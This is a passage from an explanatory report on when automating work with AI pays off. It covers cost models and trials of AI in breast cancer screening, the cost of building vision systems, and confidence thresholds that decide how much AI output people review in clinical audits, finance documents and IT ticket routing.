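The table also shows that, for every 100,000 women, keeping one human reader alongside the AI would prevent 29 more deaths than AI alone and cost the NHS £12.8 million more, or roughly £440,000 per death prevented. Some health systems would pay that. The decision depends on the value they place on a life as well as on the AI's accuracy.

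Almost all the savings come from reading labor. Two readings cost £50.22 per mammogram, while the AI costs £5.91, including £3.89 for computer systems, governance and oversight. With 70% attendance and the model's discount rate of 3.5% a year, the £44.31 difference adds up to about £163 over seven screenings, close to the published saving.

### Why the US and UK models disagree

Automating the reading of a mammogram saves a US organization one human reading and saves the NHS two, plus the occasional third when the first two readers would have disagreed.

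The AI in the UK model is also more accurate. Its accuracy data come from a Swedish trial of the commercial system Lunit Insight MMG, and with those data the model predicts slightly fewer deaths when the AI reads alone than under current practice. In the US model, the contest's best algorithm would catch only about 58% of cancers, compared with 85.6% for radiologists, if its cutoff were set to recall as many healthy women as they do. The extra missed cancers would cost about $267 per mammogram in litigation, which is more than the price of a reading.

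The third difference is the cost of a missed cancer. Hill and Roadevin count later treatment and lost health, but their listed costs don't include litigation. Suppose a woman loses three QALYs because her cancer is missed. At £20,000 each, that is £60,000, far less than the $756,156 in the US model. A lower cost per missed cancer makes it easier to justify removing the radiologist. Adding compensation payments to the UK model would not necessarily change its ranking, though, because in that model AI alone misses no more cancers than two people do.

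### Checks from Singapore and Sweden

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also starts from double reading, but in its model AI alone costs more than current practice. Replacing one radiologist with an AI saves about 316,000 Singapore dollars (SGD) per 10,000 women over 50 years and reduces false alarms from 1,761 to 1,225. Replacing both radiologists costs SGD 1.35 million more than current practice, because false alarms rise to 4,096 and each one leads to further tests.

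AI alone also misses fewer cancers than two radiologists (85 versus 144) and adds 72 QALYs at about SGD 18,700 each. Goh and colleagues prefer one radiologist with an AI, partly because false alarms cause anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. Yet their model favors AI alone by their own standard, since switching to it from one radiologist with an AI would cost about SGD 29,700 per additional QALY, below their SGD 50,000 limit for good value.

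Part of the difference from the UK comes from the AI's cutoff. The Singapore system catches 80.5% of cancers and recalls 10.7% of healthy women, while two radiologists catch 69.1% and recall 4.6%. With a cutoff strict enough to recall only 4.6% of healthy women, the AI would catch about 66% of cancers under the US model's bell-curve assumption. The share of healthy women recalled affected the Singapore model's result more than any other input. A fair test of AI alone should therefore try several cutoffs, as the US model does.

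In Sweden, the cost of reading mammograms weakens the case for using AI alone. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, study a hospital where AI scores every mammogram, two radiologists read the riskiest 30%, and one reads the rest. For 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74, this avoids 11,810 readings and saves €20,703. The AI license costs €20,840, so there is no net saving on reading.

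The model still predicts a total saving of €59,320 and a gain of 10.8 QALYs, because the AI helps radiologists find cancers earlier, when treatment is cheaper. Both figures depend on the assumption that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening. If some of these cancers would never have caused harm, finding them would add treatment costs without helping the women treated.

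Lyth and colleagues also considered letting the AI clear the lowest-risk 70% of mammograms by itself and having one radiologist read the rest. Compared with the hospital's current use of AI, this saves about €30,000 in screening costs per 1,000 women but loses 5.6 QALYs. Keeping the radiologists therefore costs at most about €5,300 per QALY, which is very good value by the usual European standards.

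| | US | UK | Singapore | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers per mammogram now | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of one reading | $167.04, apparently with imaging | £25.11 | SGD 17.50 | €2.70 |
| AI cost per mammogram | $5.96 to $42.59 | £5.91 | SGD 5 | €1.90 |
| Option the researchers favor | Partial deferral | AI alone | One radiologist and an AI | AI with one or two radiologists |

A reading costs roughly ten times as much in the UK model as in the Swedish one. Part of the gap comes from differences in salaries and in what each model counts. The Swedish figure assumes that a radiologist reads 29 mammograms an hour and leaves out time for training and administration. Lyth and colleagues point out that the reading speed and wages in an earlier British study imply a cost close to €4.80 per reading.

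If a UK reading cost £5 instead of £25.11, AI alone would save only about £15 per woman. A health loss at the low end of the UK model's interval would cancel that saving. The 100% probability in favor of AI alone therefore depends on the assumed cost per reading, which a hospital can check by timing its own readers.

In all three models that start from double reading, replacing one of the two readers with an AI in some or all cases saves money. Adding an AI without removing any labor is much less cost-effective. In the UK, adding an AI to two human readers costs about £317,000 per QALY. Goh and colleagues cite a US model of AI-assisted 3D mammography with a similar result, about $303,000 per QALY.

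### Why accuracy gets expensive

The screening models treat the AI as a product with a known price and accuracy. A firm that builds its own system also has to decide how accurate to make it. Li and colleagues estimate what that accuracy costs for 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the tasks about the error rates that employers accept.

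To estimate the cost of accuracy, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and task difficulty. They measured its error by cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. For a task of given difficulty, the loss is proportional to

α/Dᵃ + β/Tᵇ + σ/Mᶜ + G,

where D is the amount of training data, T the number of training steps, M the size of the model, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. (Here a and c are exponents, unrelated to the prices in the US model.)

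The exponents are small, so each improvement takes more resources than the last. When the model chooses between two answers, the exponent b is 0.40. Halving the part of the loss that depends on training steps then takes 2^(1/0.40), or about 5.7, times as many steps. Halving it again brings the total to 32 times the original number.

The labor saved grows only in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes. On a task with two possible answers, a small system could replace 80% of the visual work. A larger one could replace 91%, but needed four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size. On a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase raised the share from 35% to 75%. A firm may therefore do best to stop at 80% on a simple task and pay people for the rest, but may gain more from the larger system on a complex task.

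### When the fixed cost rules out automation

The firm has to pay engineers to build and maintain the system, however accurate it needs to be. Li and colleagues estimate this fixed cost at $3.49 million over five years, made up of $2.14 million to build the system and about $295,000 a year to maintain it. Even if data and computing were free and the AI did all of the visual part of the task, automation could pay for itself at their 5% discount rate only if that part cost the firm at least $767,000 a year in labor.

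Most firms have no visual task that large. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating those checks could save about $14,000 a year. At the later paper's fixed cost, the bakery would need about 266 bakers to break even.

Li and colleagues find that firms building their own systems should automate 10.8% of the work, measured by pay, that computer vision could technically do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms should automate none of it. The share of pay is much larger than the share of firms that should automate anything, because large firms employ so many people.

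The fixed cost is based on one IBM project, a forecasting system that did not involve vision, and is adjusted for wage growth since 2018. If engineering cost a tenth as much, the bakery would need only about 27 bakers for automation to pay off. It might need none of this engineering if it could buy a general AI service and give it written instructions.

### Sharing one system among many firms

The fixed cost hardly matters when firms can share a system. Li and colleagues calculate that if each narrowly defined industry shared one system per task, the proportion of exposed pay worth automating would rise from 10.8% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shared one system per task, it would rise to 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points from full automation.

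The paper's claim that partial automation is often the best outcome, even in the long run, holds in its own results mainly for firms that build alone. When costs are shared across the economy, nearly all automation is full automation.

The figures for sharing are an upper bound because they assume that a task is similar enough across firms for one system to serve them all, and they leave out the vendor's profit and each firm's cost of connecting the system to its work. A deployer should still be careful about using the 10.8% as a reason to decline, because it applies to building a system. A deployer that can buy one should compare the vendor's price with its own labor cost.

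In the 2024 model by Svanberg and colleagues, which allowed only full replacement of workers on a task, 23% of the exposed pay was worth automating. The later estimate is lower even though it also allows partial automation. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the later model uses updated costs and counts only the visual part of each task, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on their inputs.

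Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, written by two of the 2024 model's authors, reports that even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work by itself, while systems shared across industries could take over as much as 88%. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Neil Thompson, a co-author of the model, said that automating vision tasks would take decades to become economical, even if costs fell by 20% a year. Sharing could make that forecast wrong without any fall in costs, because it depends on vendors entering the market, which can happen much faster.

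### Costs that the models leave out

Li and colleagues ignore any gain in quality and assume that the AI and the workers are perfect substitutes, with no loss when work passes from one to the other. The US mammography model is based on a similar assumption, that radiologists stay as accurate when they see only the cases an algorithm sends them.

Staff shortages are also hard to express as an average wage. The UK has 29% fewer specialist radiologists than it needs, according to figures that Hill and Roadevin cite, and the gap may reach 39% by 2029. Their model prices each reading as if a reader were available. When no reader is available, declining to use AI makes women wait longer for their results, so the baseline without AI is worse than in the model.

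The models also treat the AI's accuracy as stable, and none includes a fault that affects every mammogram at once. If one AI read all of England's 1.95 million mammograms a year and a flawed update made it miss half the cancers for a month, it would miss about 400 cancers, at the Swedish detection rate of 5.1 per 1,000 mammograms. If each missed cancer meant a loss of three QALYs, the total loss would be worth about £25 million.

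Hill and Roadevin estimate that AI alone would save the NHS £26 million a year, so such a month would have to happen almost every year to cancel the savings. But if a reading cost £5, the savings would be only about £2.4 million a year, and one such month a decade would cancel them. The NHS could limit the damage by having people read a random sample of the mammograms the AI clears. The cost would depend on how many readings it takes to notice that the AI has started to miss cancers.

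## Tests on recorded outputs: how much people must check

The mammography models needed an error rate for the cases an algorithm decides alone. A deployer can measure this before launch by running the system on past cases with known answers and saving each output with its confidence score. It can then use the saved outputs to test different rules for which ones a person checks. With 1,000 such outputs, the mailroom could calculate the clerks' workload and the remaining errors at confidence thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 without running the system again.

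Replaying recorded outputs works when people see only the finished answer, because the threshold then cannot change what the system did. If a person can correct an agent halfway through a task, the correction may change everything the agent does afterwards, so the deployer has to run the agent again under each rule.

### Choosing a rule and testing it

*READY or Not*, by researchers at the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, applies this procedure to clinical audits. One audit question might be whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An AI agent searches the patient's record, gives a verdict (yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate") and states its confidence. The researchers ran 16 systems on the same 750 cases, which they split randomly into halves.

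They used one half to choose a threshold for each system. Let q be the coverage, p the system's accuracy on the cases it decides, and a the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The overall share of correct verdicts, which the paper calls reliability, is

q × p + (1 − q) × a.

No one reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. For a reliability target of 76%, they looked for the threshold that needed the least review while reaching 81% reliability. The extra five points are a safety margin, because a threshold that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often miss the target on new ones.

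They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases. A rule qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability is at least 76%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the frozen threshold sent 111 cases to review, and the system was right on 221 of the remaining 264. The rule's estimated reliability was 85.6%, with a lower limit of 82.6%, so it qualified.

If a rule fails, the deployer needs new cases to test another one. Lonkar likewise warns against loosening a threshold after seeing the test errors. The safety margin made failure much less common. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with it and only 46% without it. The rule for the model GLM-5.2 was one of those that failed despite the margin. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower limit was 72.5%. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review, too few for even perfect reviewers to have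 made it qualify.

### Equal accuracy, different workloads

On the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To meet the 76% target on the held-out cases, people had to review 39.2% of them with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.4 required 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits.

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better distinguished correct verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.50 for a signal no better than chance. Across the 16 systems, AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a deployer has to measure both.

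The two systems may not be equally accurate. The researchers picked them because their accuracy matched on one half of the cases, but the paper's breakdown by verdict implies that on the other half Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% and GPT-5.4 on 69.3%. The difference in how much people must review also depends on the target. It was half a percentage point at a target of 71% and almost 18 points at 80%.

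A signal also needs enough distinct values. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five levels of confidence, and none gave a usable threshold at the 76% target, so every case went to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUC, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for an equally accurate system. Its nearest available threshold overshot the reliability target by 11 points, so the deployer would have had to review more cases than the target required.

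A deployer with a poor confidence signal may be able to build a better one. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026), who work for the vendor Egen AI, tested a small language model that mostly answered questions about short passages. The model's stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It still looked well calibrated because its typical value was close to the model's average accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate score on the model's internal state. At a cutoff of 0.5, this score accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. The stated confidence accepted nearly all answers, of which 82% were right. The trained score worked less well on unfamiliar datasets, so a deployer would need graded answers from its own task.

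### Assumed reviewers

The clinical-audit results depend on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. *READY or Not* therefore also reports a break-even reviewer quality, which is the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a frozen rule still qualifies. For Sonnet 5, the cases it decided alone contributed at least 0.5596 to reliability, at the lower confidence limit. The break-even is the value of a that solves

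0.5596 + 0.296a = 0.76,

which is 67.7%. For GPT-5.4 it is 80.5%. A hospital whose reviewers are right 75% of the time could therefore meet the target with Sonnet 5's rule but not with GPT-5.4's.

The researchers also repeated the procedure with other assumptions about reviewers, each time choosing 496 rules, one for each of 16 systems at each of 31 targets. When they assumed reviewers were 80% accurate instead of 90%, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53% to 76%, and 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to review. If reviewing a verdict costs as much as doing the audit by hand, using any of those 311 rules amounts to not deploying the system.

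Less accurate reviewers received more cases because the target stayed the same. With the margin added, a target of 76% required 81% accuracy, which reviewers who are right 80% of the time cannot reach by themselves. The system's own decisions had to make up the difference. For nine of the 16 systems, no threshold achieved this, so every case went to people.

The answer changes when the baseline is people working alone. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, using Sonnet 5 at its original threshold would raise reliability to about 82.6% and leave people 70% fewer cases to handle. The hospital should then deploy the agent if it is cheap enough.

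If the hospital's reviewers are right 90% of the time, Sonnet 5's rule lowers reliability from 90% to 85.6%. Per case, it saves 0.704 reviews and adds 0.044 errors. Leaving out the cost of the agent, the rule is worthwhile only if an error costs less than 16 reviews (0.704/0.044). For GPT-5.4's rule, the limit is about 8 reviews. If an error costs as much as 12 reviews, only Sonnet 5's rule is worthwhile, although both rules meet the 76% target.

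The amount of review also depends on how success is defined. In 22% of the runs, the agent made a serious mistake in its procedure, though it sometimes still reached the right verdict. Counting all of those runs as failures raised average review from 53% to 70%.

### Demonstration and production standards

Many organizations first judge a tool by a demonstration, which can hide such problems. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) compared a demonstration standard with a stricter production standard on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, including extracting a fund's terms, screening names against a list and checking whether a statement's balances add up.

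Ahuja, an independent researcher, tested four models on six tasks in three setups. In the plain setup, the model just did the task. In another, it also had to cite its sources, state its confidence and decline when the document did not contain an answer. In the most elaborate setup, it did all this and then checked its own work. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations three times.

To pass the demonstration standard, a combination had to get everything right in one run on one case, and 57 did. The production standard required all of the following:

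- at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs
- identical answers when the run was repeated
- at least 95% of cited passages actually present in the source
- an AUC of at least 0.70 for stated confidence

Only 32 combinations passed. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but failed in production, 22 fell short on accuracy and 15 on confidence. Three failed only because their answers changed between runs, which a single demonstration cannot show.

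The production standard is Ahuja's own, and it compares a tool with a fixed threshold, not with how well people do the task. Every setup extracted fixed fields perfectly, but accuracy on reconciling balances was 80%. Whether 80% is a reason not to automate reconciliation depends on how often staff get the same reconciliations wrong, which the study did not measure.

Ahuja also calculated how much output people would have to check to keep the remaining errors at or below 1%. Ahuja set the thresholds using half of the cases and measured the results on the other half.

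| Setup | Output people must check | Combinations that kept errors within 1% | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Reviewers must check 100% of the plain setup's output because, without a confidence score, they have no basis for choosing what to skip. This is true even though the setup was right on 96% of the output, slightly more than the others.

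Full review can still be worthwhile when checking is quick. If extracting a fund's terms takes 20 minutes by hand and checking them takes 4, the tool saves 16 minutes even when a person checks everything. Ahuja expects this to hold for extraction, but not for work where checking an answer takes almost as long as deciding it.

Ahuja concludes that only self-checking failed to hold the error limit, but the setup with citations and confidence also exceeded it in three of 20 combinations, one fewer than self-checking. The clearer result is that self-checking nearly doubled the running time without measurably improving accuracy.

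The saving from stated confidence may be smaller on real documents. Four of the six tasks used computer-generated documents, which are cleaner. When the tools summarized real filings, the average AUC of their confidence was 0.52, barely better than chance. The right answers for generated documents are known in advance, but even so, one answer key was wrong. It marked two models' correct answers as wrong, and a third model looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every test on recorded outputs depends on the accuracy of its answer key.

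### Why hindsight understates review

Suppose 100 past answers include three wrong ones, with confidence scores of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.83. An evaluator who knows this can set the threshold at 0.84 and report that checking everything below it catches every error. In the next 100 answers, a wrong one may score 0.90 and go unchecked. A deployer does not know what scores the next errors will have, so it needs a higher threshold and more review than the evaluator reported.

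Ahuja calculated the review share with and without hindsight. In the plain setup, the share was 37.5% with hindsight and 100% without, or about 2.7 times as high. This is probably because someone who already knows the answers can exempt the tools that made almost no errors. The gap was much smaller in the setup with citations and confidence, where the share was 40% with hindsight and 49% without.

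With self-checking, people had to check 47% of the output when thresholds were set with hindsight and 44% when they were set in advance. The thresholds set in advance probably required less checking because some of them let too many errors through. A vendor's claim that people need to check only 44% of the output therefore means little without the error rate on cases not used to set the threshold.

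### When a simpler policy costs less

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests the routing of IT support requests with the same costs as in the mailroom, 1 unit for a person to route a ticket and 5 units for a wrong route. Gupta assumes that people never err, so the baseline, in which people route every ticket, costs 1 unit per ticket.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on 33,486 tickets, was right on 85% of 9,567 new ones. Full automation cost 0.763 units per ticket. Sending the doubtful tickets to people lowered the cost to 0.472 units. The classifier then routed 70.5% of tickets automatically, 95% of them correctly.

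A confidence threshold of 0.60 achieved this, although Chow's rule gives 0.80 for these costs. The classifier was underconfident. Gupta's results imply that it was right on about 85% of tickets with scores between 0.60 and 0.70, which is above the 80% that Chow's rule requires. Applying a threshold of 0.80 to the raw scores would have cost 0.556. A deployer should therefore choose its threshold using checked cases, unless it has confirmed that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right.

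Gupta also prompted four language models to route 1,000 of the tickets, each with and without examples. The best was right on 48%. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave 100% confidence on every ticket and was right on 46%. After Gupta corrected the confidence scores using checked tickets, seven of the eight versions sent every ticket to a person. The eighth routed 19 tickets, all correctly, which saved 1.9%. A running cost of 0.02 units per ticket would cancel that saving, so the help desk should decline all eight. The result is weak evidence about today's leading models, because the models tested were small or old and were given the category names without definitions.

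Deferral saved less when errors cost little relative to review. Gupta tried 16 combinations of costs for the trained classifier, and deferral beat both full automation and the human-only baseline in 14 of them. When sending a ticket to a person cost 1.5 units and routing it wrongly cost 2, the chosen deferral rule cost 0.306 units per ticket, compared with 0.305 for full automation. When the two costs were equal, the procedure chose full automation.

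Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with their model of river temperatures. When a missed warm day cost only five reviews, their learned estimator of errors led to a cost of 0.275 units a day, compared with 0.268 for full automation. When a missed day cost 100 reviews, the policies ranked as follows:

| Policy | Days an expert reviews | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.416 |
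| Learned estimator of errors | 44% | 0.567 |
| Full automation with a lower bar for predicting a warm day | 0% | 0.596 |
| Hand-made deferral rule | 55% | 0.814 |
| Expert review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| Another hand-made deferral rule | 75% | 1.244 |
| Full automation, unadjusted | 0% | about 2.6 |

One of the hand-made rules cost more than having an expert review all the days, because the model still made some very expensive misses on the quarter of days it handled alone. An agency that had tested only that rule and unadjusted automation would have concluded that it should decline to automate.

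Lowering the probability threshold for predicting "warm" removed more than three-quarters of the cost of full automation without any review, so it is a useful comparison for any deferral rule. The table assumes that experts never err. If they were right only 70% of the time, the learned estimator's policy would cost 1.563 a day even after allowing for their errors, while automation with the adjusted threshold would still cost 0.596. The cost ratios are illustrative, so the policies could rank differently for a real agency.

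A simple rule also did well in the clinical audits. *READY or Not* tested sending every "indeterminate" verdict to review, along with any yes or no verdict of low confidence. Average review fell from 53% to 49%. This was unexpected, because "indeterminate" can be the right answer, and reviewing correct verdicts wastes reviewers' time. But indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for the others, so the type of verdict helped predict errors. The rule would become wasteful if a later model got better at recognizing indeterminate cases.

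### How many checked cases a rule needs

A deployer may also have to keep most cases with people because it has not yet checked enough of the system's answers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied this with questions about financial reports. One AI writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first AI can revise its answer. The deployer has to choose a rule, which sets the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. Before launch, experts check a sample of the answers that passed, and a rule qualifies only if a statistical test gives strong evidence that its error rate is below 5%. If no rule qualifies, every question goes to an expert.

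As the number of expert checks grew, the average share of questions the AI handled alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The system did not change, so the low initial share reflected a lack of evidence. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

The number of checks needed follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that one rule's error rate is below 5%, experts must check 59 answers and find no errors. If the deployer compares 20 rules, one may look safe by luck. When the 5% chance of a mistaken approval is divided equally among the 20 rules, the first rule to be approved needs 117 error-free answers. Cho and Sun use a more refined version of this correction.

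These numbers assume independent cases. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) finds that statistical guarantees for automatically accepted results can fail when a test has few tasks and many repeated runs of each. Ahuja's 72 combinations produced 5,093 outputs, which is about 71 each, or about 24 each without the repeats. A combination with no errors in 24 outputs could still have an error rate of up to 12%, so passing the 99% accuracy test is weak evidence of 99% accuracy.

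Tests of this size are too small to assess the risk of rare large losses. Even if 375 clinical audits found no such loss, the upper limit on the risk would still be 0.8%.

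## Trials and experiments with human reviewers

Tests on recorded outputs have to assume how accurate reviewers will be. Real reviewers may follow wrong advice, dismiss good advice, or pay less attention because the system is usually right. The best evidence on whether partial deferral works with real reviewers comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers have tested it in studies of tens of thousands of women each.

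### MASAI: always at least one reader

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). Reading work was 44% lower in the AI group, which implies that about one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

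The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a set margin of 20%. The upper limit of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, which is within that margin, so AI-supported screening passed.

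The confidence interval is also consistent with no difference, and the gap between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a 12% reduction.

Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, with almost the same rate of false alarms. However, the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomly assigned groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so many of the additional ones were probably still undiscovered in the control group after two years. The next screening will find some of them, and others might never have caused harm. The Swedish cost model assumed that every additional cancer would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening. Even at the favorable end of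 the trial's confidence interval, the AI group would have had only about 33 fewer interval cancers, so the model probably overstates the benefit.

The MASAI trial supports removing the second reader from most mammograms. A radiologist read every image, so coverage was zero and the trial did not test removing both readers. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and a less experienced single reader might miss more cancers.

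### AITIC: mammograms that nobody reads

The AITIC trial in Spain, led by the physician Esperanza Elías-Cabot, went further and let an AI system clear low-risk scans with no human reading. Two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support. The trial applied both this strategy and the standard one, in which two radiologists read every scan, to the same 31,301 women. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the AI strategy reduced reading work by 63.6%, so the system decided almost two-thirds of the cases by itself. Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the AI strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

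Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 1,000 women, a screening program would therefore save about 1,270 readings, find one more cancer and recall seven more women.

Clearing low-risk scans cannot have caused the additional recalls, because a cleared scan never leads to a recall. All recalls under the AI strategy came from the one-third of scans that radiologists read with AI support, and they recalled more women from that third than the standard readers recalled from all the scans. The additional cancers found must also have come from supported reading, since clearing scans can only reduce the number found. AITIC therefore tested two changes together, and a program could adopt the clearing without the AI support.

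Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations that replayed past screenings, and found that using AI to decide how many people read each scan left detection unchanged and lowered recalls by 11%. Because these simulations keep the radiologists' past decisions fixed, they cannot show whether radiologists become quicker to recall patients when an AI marks something suspicious.

The results also differed by type of scan. With ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed about the same while reading work fell by 65.5%. Replacing readers was therefore most clearly worthwhile with tomosynthesis.

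AITIC cannot compare interval cancers, because the standard readers also saw every scan. If they caught a cancer that the AI had cleared, it could not later appear as an interval cancer.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* indicates how many cancers an AI would miss by clearing examinations. If the AI had cleared the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores, it would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists found at screening. It would also have missed 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not caught either.

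Having two people read all the cleared scans would therefore take about 13,300 readings for each of the 107 cancers. That would cost about £334,000 per cancer at the UK cost model's £25.11 per reading, or about €36,000 at the Swedish model's €2.70. A health system could reasonably decide that the readings are worth paying for at the Swedish cost but not at the UK cost.

### ScreenTrustCAD and its AI-only arm

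Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested an AI as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's conclusions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found:

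| Who reads first | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

In the method called "AI alone", the AI did the first reading by itself. It cleared 94.3% of the mammograms, and radiologists discussed the other 5.7%. This method found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and led to 47% fewer recalls. If every flag had led straight to a recall, 3,162 women would have been recalled, almost twice as many as with the standard method. The radiologists' discussions prevented about 2,300 of those recalls.

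A hospital that used the AI alone might get different results. In the trial, the radiologists in the discussion knew when two colleagues had already looked at an image and found nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists more willing to dismiss the AI's flags. Without those earlier readings, they might recall more women and find more cancers.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis, reports that radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag. The radiologists evidently demanded stronger evidence when the flag came from the AI. They probably dismissed some cancers as a result, but the number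 is unknown because the women they did not recall had no further tests.

Like AITIC, ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers between strategies. No trial has yet randomly assigned women to screening in which AI alone clears mammograms, then counted the cancers that appear later. Such a trial would provide the strongest evidence on removing all human readers from low-risk mammograms.

### AI in live screening services

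Larger studies without random assignment also report gains. In *PRAIM Studie*, 119 radiologists in Germany chose for themselves whether to use AI while screening 463,094 women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Some of that difference may come from which radiologists chose the AI and when they used it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) found larger and more precise gains in non-randomized studies than in trials, as one would expect if such choices inflated the results.

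Live use also brings failures that a test on old images would not reveal. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a software error at a Scottish screening service kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. The AI then excluded another 1,260 examinations that did not meet its criteria. The women still got their results because radiologists were reading every mammogram anyway, but a service without radiologists would have left more than a third of its mammograms unread.

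HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that an AI exceeded the target recall rate when researchers in London first tried it on current cases. They had to adjust the study's criteria, and its recall rate still stayed higher. The AI was faster, though, finishing a reading in an average of 17.7 minutes, while women waited an average of 2.08 days for the first human reader.

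England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The AI systems in the completed trials date from around 2021, so current systems may be better than those trials' results suggest.

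### Why good advice can fail to help

In mammography, AI support usually helped radiologists find more cancers, but an experiment with chest X-rays had a less favorable result. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, hired 180 radiologists to diagnose 324 past cases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the answer key.

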